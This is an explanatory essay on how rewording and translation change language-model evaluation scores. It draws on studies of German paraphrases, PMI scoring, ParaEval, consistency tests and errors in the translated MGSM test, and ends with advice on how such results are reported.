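Poelman and de Lhoneux used 1,997 English news sentences, each with four German versions taken from research on grading translation software. Researchers often grade a program by counting how many words and phrases its output shares with a human translation. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that this method rewards programs for imitating translators' habits, so they collected more varied German versions.

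The first version came from a 2019 translation competition. For the second, ten professional linguists translated the English again without translation software. Other linguists then paraphrased both. In a trial on 100 sentences the linguists changed very little, so Freitag and colleagues told them to paraphrase "as much as possible" without changing the meaning. The instructions were to note the key concepts, write a new version without looking at the old one, and then compare the two and change any phrases that were still too similar. One headline shows how far this could go (the German versions appear here in English, but the lengths are those of the German):

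| Version | Wording | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| English original | The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle. | 69 |
| German translation | The bells of St. Martin fall silent because churches in Harlem have problems. | 75 |
| German paraphrase | The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent. | 77 |
| Another German paraphrase | The churches in Harlem are struggling with problems, and so the bells of St. Martin no longer ring. | 97 |

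Poelman and de Lhoneux scored all the sentences with their European Parliament models, using per-token loss, bits per character and mean reciprocal rank. If a score measured only meaning, it would be roughly the same for all four German versions of a sentence. They also set a more lenient test, which requires only that all four German scores fall on the same side of the English score. If the English score falls among the German ones, German looks easier or harder than English depending on which version the test set contains.

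The English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores in 47% to 52% of cases, depending on the score and the model. If the five scores were in random order, this would happen 60% of the time, so the ranking of the two languages on a single sentence is not much more reliable than chance. The percentage also depends on the number of German versions (in random order, it would be 33% with two and 80% with nine), so it isn't a fixed error rate for parallel text.

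### Averages, and how to reverse them

Poelman and de Lhoneux then averaged the scores over all 1,997 sentences. These are the figures from the corrected version of their paper, with per-token loss in nats:

| Model | Score | Four original German sets | English | Four sorted German sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per language | Per-token loss | 6.43 to 6.64 | 6.91 | 5.89 to 7.23 |
| One per language | Bits per character | 2.09 to 2.20 | 2.27 | 1.82 to 2.44 |
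| One per language | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.196 to 0.212 | 0.186 | 0.146 to 0.260 |
| Multilingual | Per-token loss | 6.81 to 7.02 | 7.05 | 6.25 to 7.60 |
| Multilingual | Bits per character | 2.40 to 2.51 | 2.54 | 2.13 to 2.77 |
| Multilingual | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.225 to 0.237 | 0.214 | 0.174 to 0.287 |

In the original sets, German always looked easier to predict than English. Poelman and de Lhoneux then rearranged the same German sentences into four new sets. For each English sentence, they put the German translation that scored as easiest to predict into the first set, the next easiest into the second, and so on. Each new set is still a complete translation of the English text, but German looks easier than English in the easiest set and harder in the hardest, with every score and model they used.

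The models were small and were trained on parliamentary speeches, so they predicted news badly. A loss of 6.91 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,000. Poelman and de Lhoneux argue that larger models would change the values but not remove the inconsistency.

### Is sorting a fair test?

Nobody would produce the sorted sets by accident. If we picked one of the four versions of each sentence at random, the chance of picking the easiest every time would be 1 in 4¹⁹⁹⁷, a number with about 1,200 digits.

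We can estimate from the published averages how much chance differences in wording affect a randomly chosen set. For the single-language models, the easiest and hardest sets are 1.34 nats apart. The highest and lowest of four random values from a bell curve are about 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, so the versions of a typical sentence have a standard deviation of roughly 0.65 nats per token. Averaging over 1,997 sentences divides this by about 45, which leaves 0.015 nats. The smallest gap between English and an original German set is 0.27 nats, so on this estimate chance differences in wording could not have reversed the ranking, and the sorted sets are a worst case.

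The same estimate is also a reason to take the worst case seriously. If the original four sets differed only by luck, their averages would typically span about 0.03 nats, but they span 0.21, seven times as much. Something about how people produced the sets must have made some consistently easier to predict, and adding more sentences of the same kinds would not remove that difference. The cause could be a difference between translating and paraphrasing, or between the habits of different linguists.

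Even a moderate preference can change the result if it is consistent. The German average over all four versions is about 6.55 nats. If a translator chose the hardest version of about half the sentences and chose at random for the rest, German would lose its advantage over English. With the multilingual model, choosing the hardest version of one sentence in five would be enough. Translators have consistent preferences, and a client may ask for plain language throughout. A test set translated by a language model would probably contain easier versions than average, because language models tend to produce wordings to which they assign high probability.

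The comparison was also one-sided, because only German had several versions. Each English sentence's score depends on its particular wording too, and scoring a set of English paraphrases would show how much.

### A reply that uses only translations

Yang and colleagues, in *Apples to Apples?*, object that Poelman and de Lhoneux mixed translations with paraphrases and didn't test sentence-level loss. They repeated the experiment with only the two direct translations and added sentence-level loss. They also made two new sets, one with the lower-scoring translation of each sentence and one with the higher-scoring translation. They used the English and German models from their larger experiment.

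English had a lower sentence-level loss than all four German sets. But the ranking of the two languages on perplexity, per-token loss and mean reciprocal rank changed with the choice of German set, especially for vocabularies of about 33,000 tokens or more.

Yang and colleagues also tested how many sentences a comparison needs. They drew fifteen random samples at each of several sizes. The rankings were unstable with 1 to 100 sentences but settled at around 500. We would expect this if mismatches on individual sentences are mostly noise, since averaging 500 independent values reduces their random variation by a factor of about 22.

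A consistent ranking across translations isn't enough to show that sentence-level loss is trustworthy. Bits per character and bits per byte also ranked the languages consistently, but their rankings differed from that of sentence-level loss. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the two measures' consistency to spelling and encoding, which affect every translation in the same way.

The two groups also disagree about which language is easier. German was easier in Poelman and de Lhoneux's averages, while English was easier by the sentence-level loss of Yang's models. Sentence length could explain much of this difference. In Poelman and de Lhoneux's single-language models, German had 3% to 8% fewer bits per character than English. German sentences about 9% longer than the English ones would cancel even the 8% advantage. If they were longer still, English would have fewer total bits per sentence,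 so the same models could rank German as easier per character and English as easier per sentence. The German translation of the Harlem headline is 9% longer than the original.

### Why the reply had an easier task

A ranking stays the same under a different translation if the gap between the languages is large compared with the spread among the translations. Using total instead of per-token loss doesn't generally reduce that spread, and can make it much larger when wordings differ in length, as in the chess example. The longest version of the Harlem headline has 29% more characters than the direct translation, so at the same number of bits per character it would also have 29% more bits in total.

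Yang and colleagues reduced the spread differently, by leaving out the paraphrases. Sorting also has less effect with only two versions of each sentence. The lower of two values drawn from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of four is 1.03 below. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that with the paraphrases included, the easiest German set might have a lower loss than English, even at the sentence level. Their experiment therefore supports a claim about professional translations of English news into German, but it doesn't establish that the ranking would hold for every faithful rewording. Neither group tested another pair of languages.

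### Do free paraphrases keep the meaning?

Yang and colleagues left out the paraphrases because they doubt that paraphrases mean the same thing. People use "Do you know how to play chess?" to ask whether someone knows the rules, but they might also use "Can you play chess?" to ask whether a board is available or whether playing is allowed. They think even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may not be fully equivalent. Yang and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect a model to give paraphrases similar probabilities.

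The conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on a difference in meaning. In the film example, "At eight" and "Eight o'clock" mean the same, but their surprisals differ by 2 bits even for a perfect model. Poelman and de Lhoneux leave open whether some choice of languages and technical settings would give consistent scores for paraphrases. This seems impossible in general for losses, because an accurate model has to give a common wording a higher probability than a rare one.

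Larger models also give very different probabilities to matching texts. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is", but only 0.13 after the German equivalent. The surprisals are about 0.15 and 2.96 bits. The German sentence can continue in other ways, so the lower probability doesn't show that the model gives another city a higher probability. The paper argues against forcing a model to give translations equal probabilities, because that would ignore real differences between the languages.

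Freitag and colleagues also collected evidence on how much meaning the German paraphrases lost. They asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how adequately each German version expressed the English. The two translations averaged only 85.3 and 86.7, and their paraphrases averaged 81.8 and 80.8. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from the rating method, because a sentence that follows the English word order is easier to check against the original.

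The "as" in the English Harlem headline can mean "while" or "because", but the German translation means only "because". Both paraphrases keep this narrower meaning, so on this point they are no less faithful than the translation.

The ratings could help settle the dispute if someone repeated the four-version test using only the sentences whose paraphrases were rated as highly as the translations. If the German scores were still as spread out, lost meaning could not be the main cause of the spread.

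### Translations are a narrow sample of a language

Leaving out paraphrases has a drawback, because translators tend to follow the original. Freitag and colleagues' direct translations often keep the English order of phrases. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that all 1,997 sentences in the test set were originally English, so the German is always the translation. Two German translations of a sentence may therefore resemble each other partly because both resemble the English.

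*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) provides evidence that the original language leaves systematic traces in a translation. The researchers trained each model on English translations from one language and tested it on translations from others. The models did better when the two original languages had more similar grammar. A second translator working from the same original may leave the same traces, so averaging over many translations won't necessarily remove them.

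The choice of reference wording can affect which translation programs look best, and the version closest to the English original isn't always the most useful standard. Freitag and colleagues compared an automatic word-overlap score with human judgments of 22 translation programs. When they used the competition's translation as the standard, the score put roughly 86% of the pairs of programs in the same order as the human judges did. With a paraphrase of that translation, the figure rose to about 90%, although raters considered the paraphrase less adequate.

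### What averaging removes

The identity that splits a sentence's bits between meaning and wording helps explain why averages can be stable even if they also measure things other than what a model has learned. The explanation below is an inference from that identity, not an experimental result.

Over many sentences, common and rare wordings balance out, and the average loss from the choice of wording approaches a value typical of the language. Adding more sentences doesn't remove this loss, and it is higher in a language that offers more choice of wording.

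If a second language had only one way to say each of the film times in the earlier example, English would have a higher loss even with perfect models. The difference would be the 1.29 bits that the choice of English wording adds to each answer on average. The amount added varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.69 bits, so the measured average is typically off by about 0.22 bits with ten answers and about 0.03 with 500. A larger sample makes us more certain of the gap, but the gap has nothing to do with how well either model has learned its language.

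If a ranking of languages settles after 500 sentences, the model may know one language better, or the languages may differ in how much choice of wording they offer. A larger sample would make the ranking more stable in either case. Translators' habits can also have a lasting effect, because a translator who always prefers common phrases lowers the average loss across all the sentences.

Yang and colleagues consider any such lasting difference a separate kind of bias from the effects of tokenizers and alphabets, because it comes from the languages themselves and not from engineers' decisions. That distinction is reasonable for describing how predictable a language's texts are. But for a developer who wants to know which language needs more training data, a gap caused by freedom of wording is as misleading as one caused by the tokenizer.

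Languages plausibly differ in this way. German uses articles to mark who is doing what, so both *Der Mann sieht den Hund* and *Den Hund sieht der Mann* mean that the man sees the dog. Swapping the two nouns in English changes who sees whom. The two German orders differ in emphasis, which counts as wording here. If German speakers used both equally often, this choice alone would add one bit to the sentence. *Quantifying Word Order Freedom in Dependency Corpora* (Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson, 2015) developed measures of how far word order can vary while a sentence keeps its meaning. But word order is only one source of choice. A language with strict word order might have more synonyms, so it could offer more or less choice overall.

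### How to measure the freedom of wording

Researchers could measure the difference directly by showing the same pictures or short films to many native speakers of two languages and asking them to describe particular events. Using pictures instead of sentences would avoid the influence of an original text. Bilingual judges would then group descriptions with the same meaning across both languages, and the researchers would calculate the entropy of the wordings within each group.

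Suppose the average loss per sentence were 50 bits for the German descriptions and 40 for matching English ones. If choosing the wording took 16 bits in German and 10 in English, 6 bits of the 10-bit difference would come from the greater freedom of wording in German, and the other 4 from the model's poorer knowledge of German. Both sets of descriptions would have to express the same meanings equally often, or differences in what people chose to say would distort the result.

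Some suitable data already exist for short sentences. The language-learning company Duolingo (2020) released English sentences with many accepted translations into Portuguese, Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, and used learners' answers to estimate how common each translation was. Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues (2020), who built the collection, wanted programs to produce the full range of translations learners were likely to give. One example is a question about whether an explanation is clear. A translator into Portuguese can choose between two verbs for "is" and two nouns for "explanation", and can include or omit an article. Choosing among the eight resulting sentences would take 3 bits if all were equally common, but Duolingo notes that they aren't, so the true figure is lower.

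Such figures would let researchers compare how much wording can vary in different languages when the English prompts match. But learners translating from English are likely to stay close to its wording, so their answers may not show how people would express the same thought unprompted.

The entropy of the wording is much harder to estimate for longer sentences. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, built a tool for compactly recording the many correct translations of a sentence, and found that ordinary sentences have billions. Ten places in a sentence with eight interchangeable phrases each are enough for about a billion versions, and choosing one would take 30 bits if all were equally likely. A hundred speakers giving one wording each could supply at most a hundred different wordings, so an entropy calculated from their counts could not exceed about 6.6 bits, even if the true value were 25.

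Researchers could also use large collections of translations for a test that doesn't require knowing how often people use each wording. They would add up the probabilities that a model gives to all the recorded wordings of a meaning, then take the surprisal of the sum. In the film example, the three ways of saying eight have a total probability of 0.80, so the result is 0.32 bits regardless of which one a translator picked. If researchers did the same in another language, the choice of wording would no longer affect the comparison. The sum would have to include nearly all the likely wordings in both languages, though, because a language with more missing wordings would look harder to predict than it is.

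## What happens to test results when questions or answers are reworded or translated?

Developers also judge models by how well they answer test questions. In many multiple-choice tests, a program computes the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, and records the most probable option as the model's choice, rather than having the model write an answer. This method is repeatable and takes little computation, but an option's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so wording can affect the score even though each answer is marked right or wrong.

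### Why a model might choose the puddle

One question in the CommonsenseQA test asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a correct answer that isn't an option. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Wordings with the same meaning share the available probability, which leaves less for the one on the list.

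Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.50, "bath" 0.20, "whirlpool bath" 0.02 and "puddle" 0.03. The three terms for a bath total 0.72, which is 24 times the probability of "puddle". But if the correct option is worded "whirlpool bath", and "bathtub" and "bath" aren't options, the scoring program records "puddle" as the model's answer because it is more probable than "whirlpool bath". "Whirlpool bath" has a surprisal of 5.64 bits, of which 0.47 come from the meaning and 5.17 from the wording. "Puddle" has a surprisal of 5.06 bits, so the model loses the point entirely because of the wording.

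Holtzman and colleagues describe a similar case with GPT-3. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, the model gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would solve the problem, but nobody can list them all. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral text, such as "the answer is:". If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 after the neutral text and "puddle" has 0.001, the ratios are 200 and 30, so this method chooses the bath. The logarithm of this ratio is called *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. Isaac uses the same quantity to measure how much smoke indicates a fire.

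With the largest version of GPT-3, PMI raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

To check that competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in a test about causes and effects. The original version compares how probable "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" are after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares how probable "the bar closed" is after each reason. Every option is then scored on the same text, so different wordings can't compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the logarithm of the answer's probability from about −16 to about −20 in the original version, but the score stayed at about −12 in the reversed version.

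Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason raw probabilities did worse than PMI, but their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Across the eight models they tested, PMI on the original questions beat raw probability by an average of 2.9 points. Reversing the questions, which removes the competition, raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points and lowered it for three of the models. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the less natural phrasing of the reversed questions, but PMI may also help for reasons unrelated to competition.

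### When the correction stopped helping

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed how to tell when competition between wordings of the same answer can't have changed which answer was chosen. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to other words for a puddle, the total for that answer would be 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

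A simple way to reduce competition between different wordings of the same answer is to list the options in the question, so that the model can tell which wording to use. If the options have letters and the model answers with a letter, nearly all the probability goes to those letters. In models trained to follow instructions, when the prompt listed the options and gave two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of answers.

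PMI generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models in these experiments. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it penalizes an answer that fits many questions, because such an answer is also probable after a neutral text. Showing the options didn't help every model, and two that were trained only to predict text did best without them.

PMI therefore remains in use for some tests but not others. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, includes a comparison in which PMI gave the highest accuracy for two thirds of the models on one test and for none on another. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses PMI on three tests and divides by the number of characters on five others. Both methods are for models that haven't been further trained on instructions. Developers often test such models, for example to decide which training text to use.

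### The same knowledge in different words

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured the effect of wording by training models on the same content. One model learned from 120 billion tokens of English educational web text, and another learned from a Spanish translation of it. They then took the ARC-Easy test in their own languages. These are the results for models with a billion parameters:

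| How the answers were scored | English model, % right | Spanish model, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| Log-probability divided by characters | 66.6 | 60.7 |
| Log-probability divided by tokens | 65.7 | 57.7 |
| PMI | 61.2 | 56.9 |
| The model writes its own answer | 33.1 | 33.2 |

The English model led by 4 to 8 points whenever a program ranked the options, but the two models scored equally well when they wrote their own answers. Part of the gap came from the prompts, since the gap in raw probability shrank to 2.3 points with five worked examples and instructions in each model's own language.

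A comparison within English suggests that wording causes the rest. Janeiro and colleagues translated English training text into Spanish and back, then trained another English model on the result. It scored 70.0% on ARC-Easy, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the original wording. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation, it scored 40.1%, compared with 44.5% for the model trained on the original.

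Their remedy, ParaEval, has a language model write up to five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and then scores each option by its most probable wording. This cut the gap between the two English models to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and put the model trained on the reworded text 1.3 points ahead on HellaSwag. The gaps between English and Spanish fell from as much as 3.8 points to about half a point or less on all four tests and at all three model sizes.

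Rewording the wrong options affects accuracy as much as rewording the right one. When Janeiro and colleagues put only the right answer in its most probable wording, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points. When they did this only for the wrong answers, it fell by about 12. When they reworded both, the English model scored slightly lower than on the original test, which suggests that awkwardly phrased wrong answers had made some questions easier.

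Both models still scored about 70% on ARC-Easy, far above chance, so ParaEval didn't close the gap there by adding so much noise that every model would get the same score. But the experiment assumes that machine translation preserves all the knowledge in a text. If translation lost some facts, part of the original gap was real, and ParaEval hid it.

Scoring each answer by its most probable wording also doesn't fully remove competition between wordings. Suppose a right answer has a probability of 0.50, divided equally among ten wordings, and a wrong answer has a single wording with a probability of 0.06. Each wording of the right answer has a probability of only 0.05, so ParaEval picks the wrong answer. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings would avoid this, but would favour whichever answer had the more complete list of paraphrases.

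### Counting shared words

When models write their own answers, someone has to decide whether an answer matches the correct one. For translations, one method is to count the words shared with a human version, but this can favour a wrong answer. Freitag and colleagues tried to improve this method with their German paraphrases. If the human version is "The film starts at eight", the wrong translation "The film starts at nine" shares four of its five words with it and scores higher than the correct translation "The screening begins at 8 pm", which shares only two of its six.

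More varied human translations reduce this problem, but a correct answer can still differ from all of them.

Question-answering tests often use an even stricter method that accepts only answers on a fixed list. Janeiro and colleagues added natural phrasings in each language to these lists, including local forms of names, and also changed the prompts. The small English model's lead over the Spanish one fell from 2.2 points to almost zero on one trivia test, and from 6.1 to 4.4 on another. When three language models judged the answers instead, the remaining gaps fell below 2 points.

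A judge that compares meanings can accept "8 pm" for "eight" and reject "nine". Many researchers now use language models as judges, but Janeiro and colleagues cite evidence that these models are biased toward certain writing styles, longer answers and their own output. Grading by meaning also requires a standard for how similar two answers must be, as does calculating semantic entropy. It usually introduces less error than it removes, but researchers have to measure the error it introduces.

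### Asking the same question in other words

Even with perfect grading, a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Researchers were testing this before chatbots became widespread. Janeiro and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Yanai Elazar and others on measuring and improving the consistency of language models.

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, used consistency to test whether a model's understanding depends on form. They had GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, paraphrase English questions or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. Then they asked it both versions and counted how often the answers agreed. Having the model write the second version should ensure that both mean the same thing to it. Because the model's output varies slightly at random, they also asked the original English questions twice.

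The model answered 117 questions about who won medals in Olympic downhill skiing. It gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when a question was repeated word for word and 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased, so rewording changed about 32 more answers than repetition did. Fewer than 38% of its answers were correct in any wording.

The model's accuracy was nevertheless similar in each version, so average accuracy can hide inconsistency. A model that gets 70% of questions right in each of two wordings could still get as many as 60% of them right in only one wording.

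A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Ohmer and colleagues illustrate this with a model that wrongly names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. Even perfect consistency doesn't prove that a model's understanding is independent of form, because the model might have learned the right answer separately in each language. That explanation would predict more consistency on tasks the model is good at, which is what they found with GPT-3.5. On a test of whether one sentence entails another, its answers to the English and German versions agreed only 51.2% of the time.

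### Typos do more harm than paraphrases

Newer models handle paraphrases better. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing and other changes to words |
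|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5 | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.88 | 7.49 |

GPT-5 is the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers suggest it may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. Paraphrases written by people might lower scores more.

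In 63% of cases, a single change to the questions altered the ranking of the models. Two models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places, so a new ranking doesn't mean that the scores changed a lot. But developers often advertise small leads on such tests, and a change of wording can reverse them.

Romanou and colleagues also separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a model takes a test of ten questions in many wordings. It always gets six right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half of the wordings. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its average score is 0.7 and the variance of its results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two questions with mixed results have a variance of 0.25 each and the other eight have none, so the average variance within a question is 0.05. Changes in wording therefore account for 0.05 of the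 0.21, or about 24%, and differences between questions account for the rest. In the actual tests, wording accounted for as much as half of the variance for some models. The measured share is an upper limit, because each question was run only once per wording and some answers might have changed by chance.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

The most demanding recent test of consistency comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with different names, a different order of clauses or a different picture layout. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and estimated how often a model would be right on four tries at each of the four variants, or sixteen times in all. The five best models scored as follows:

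| Model | One try, % right | Four tries at the same question, % all right | Four tries at all four variants, % all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Average | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.8 |

Repeating a question lowers these models' scores by only 1.4 points on average. Most of the drop comes from requiring correct answers to all four variants. Failing one variant was only weakly related to failing the others, and most of the families in which a top model made any mistake had only one problematic variant. If a model either had or lacked the skill that a family tests, it would pass or fail the variants together, and the last column would be close to the one before it.

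The test doesn't establish that small changes of wording confuse the models, because the variants aren't paraphrases, and a change may also change the right answer. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one family of variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same one, which suggests that it was harder in a way the researchers hadn't intended.

Images appear in 58% of the questions, and errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On questions without images, the nine best models answered correctly on all sixteen tries in 83% to 97% of families. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the figures don't apply to easy questions in general.

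A Gemini model graded the answers, and a Claude model then checked the ones marked wrong. It flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct, so correct answers graded as wrong by mistake can't explain much of the drop.

### How a translated test can go wrong

When a test is translated, the translator's mistakes can affect the results as well as the change in wording. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French. Other models also did badly in French, although they had presumably been trained on a lot of French text.

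More than half of the French deficit came from the way a program read numbers in the answers. It used English punctuation rules, with a comma between thousands and a point before decimals. In French, a model may write two thousand as "2.000", which the program read as 2. It would also have read a price of "15,00" as 1500. Allowing for French number formats raised GPT-5's score by 10 points.

Correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. Peter and colleagues give examples from the German version. One question asks how many girls are *not* in the Girl Scouts, but the translation omitted "not". Another says that every second glass costs 60% of the price, but the translation said "each additional glass". They also rewrote 22 of the English questions, mostly to remove ambiguity. After all the changes, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, a difference of three questions.

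The correction method made this result more likely. Peter and colleagues looked for errors in questions that most strong models had failed, had Gemini translate them again, and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they tried again or reworded the original. This process could have made a question easier even if it had been translated correctly and was simply hard for models in French. The errors they describe are real, but the remaining gap of 1.2 points may be an underestimate.

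Weaker models still had larger gaps after the corrections. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili, and an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters scored 99.6% and 81.2%. So faulty questions and misread answers together explain most of the gap for the best models, but smaller models seem worse at solving problems in some languages.

A correct translation can still be a poor test of how useful a model is to speakers of the language. A question about American tax forms tests knowledge of American taxes, even in perfect Finnish. A Finnish developer may care more about Finnish taxes, but a question about those has no natural English counterpart for comparison. Some test collections therefore include both kinds of question. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) used a Finnish collection that mixes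 translated English tests with tasks written in Finnish, and added questions about regional knowledge to their French tests. Reporting results for the two kinds separately would help, because translated questions are better for comparing languages and local ones show what a model knows about a place. *Apples to Apples?* notes that conclusions about which languages a model handles best also depend heavily on the task.

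### What to report

Qian and colleagues show that the ranking of models can depend heavily on scoring choices that readers rarely see. They tested six small Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, to find out which collection was best. They scored the models in two reasonable ways. One method ranked the full text of the answer options and counted right answers. The other labelled the options with letters and used the probability of the right letter. The collection that ranked first under one method ranked last under the other, and 12 of the 15 pairs of models switched order.

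Qian and colleagues then compared hundreds of combinations of such choices by whether scores rose steadily during training, stood out clearly from chance and gave stable rankings. Using several wordings of the instructions worked better than using one, both for small models and for three larger ones. Whether they averaged the scores for the different wordings or took the highest made little difference. They acknowledge that a score can be informative by these criteria without measuring the right thing.

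A sound report should therefore give results for several wordings and show how much they vary. Suppose two models take a test in five wordings:

| Model | Scores in five wordings, % | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82, 76, 79, 74, 79 | 78 | 74 to 82 |
| B | 79, 80, 79, 78, 79 | 79 | 78 to 80 |

On the first wording alone, model A scores three points higher than model B. Averaged over all the wordings, model B scores slightly higher, and its score is much less sensitive to wording. The report should also include how many questions each model answered correctly in one wording but incorrectly in another, since averages can hide these changes. Repeating the test with the same wording, as Ohmer and colleagues did, shows how many of the changes happen by chance.

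Readers also need to know who wrote the paraphrases and how the answers were graded. If a language model did either, people should check a sample of its work. Publishing the models' full answers would let others find mistakes like the misread French numbers without rerunning the test.

For translated tests, people who know both languages should work through each question in both versions and compare the answers. MGSM was professionally translated and still contained errors. Checking only the questions that models fail can miss such errors, because models can infer the intended meaning of a faulty question. One MGSM translation had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", and most models still gave the expected answer. Peter and colleagues found the mistake only by reading the question.
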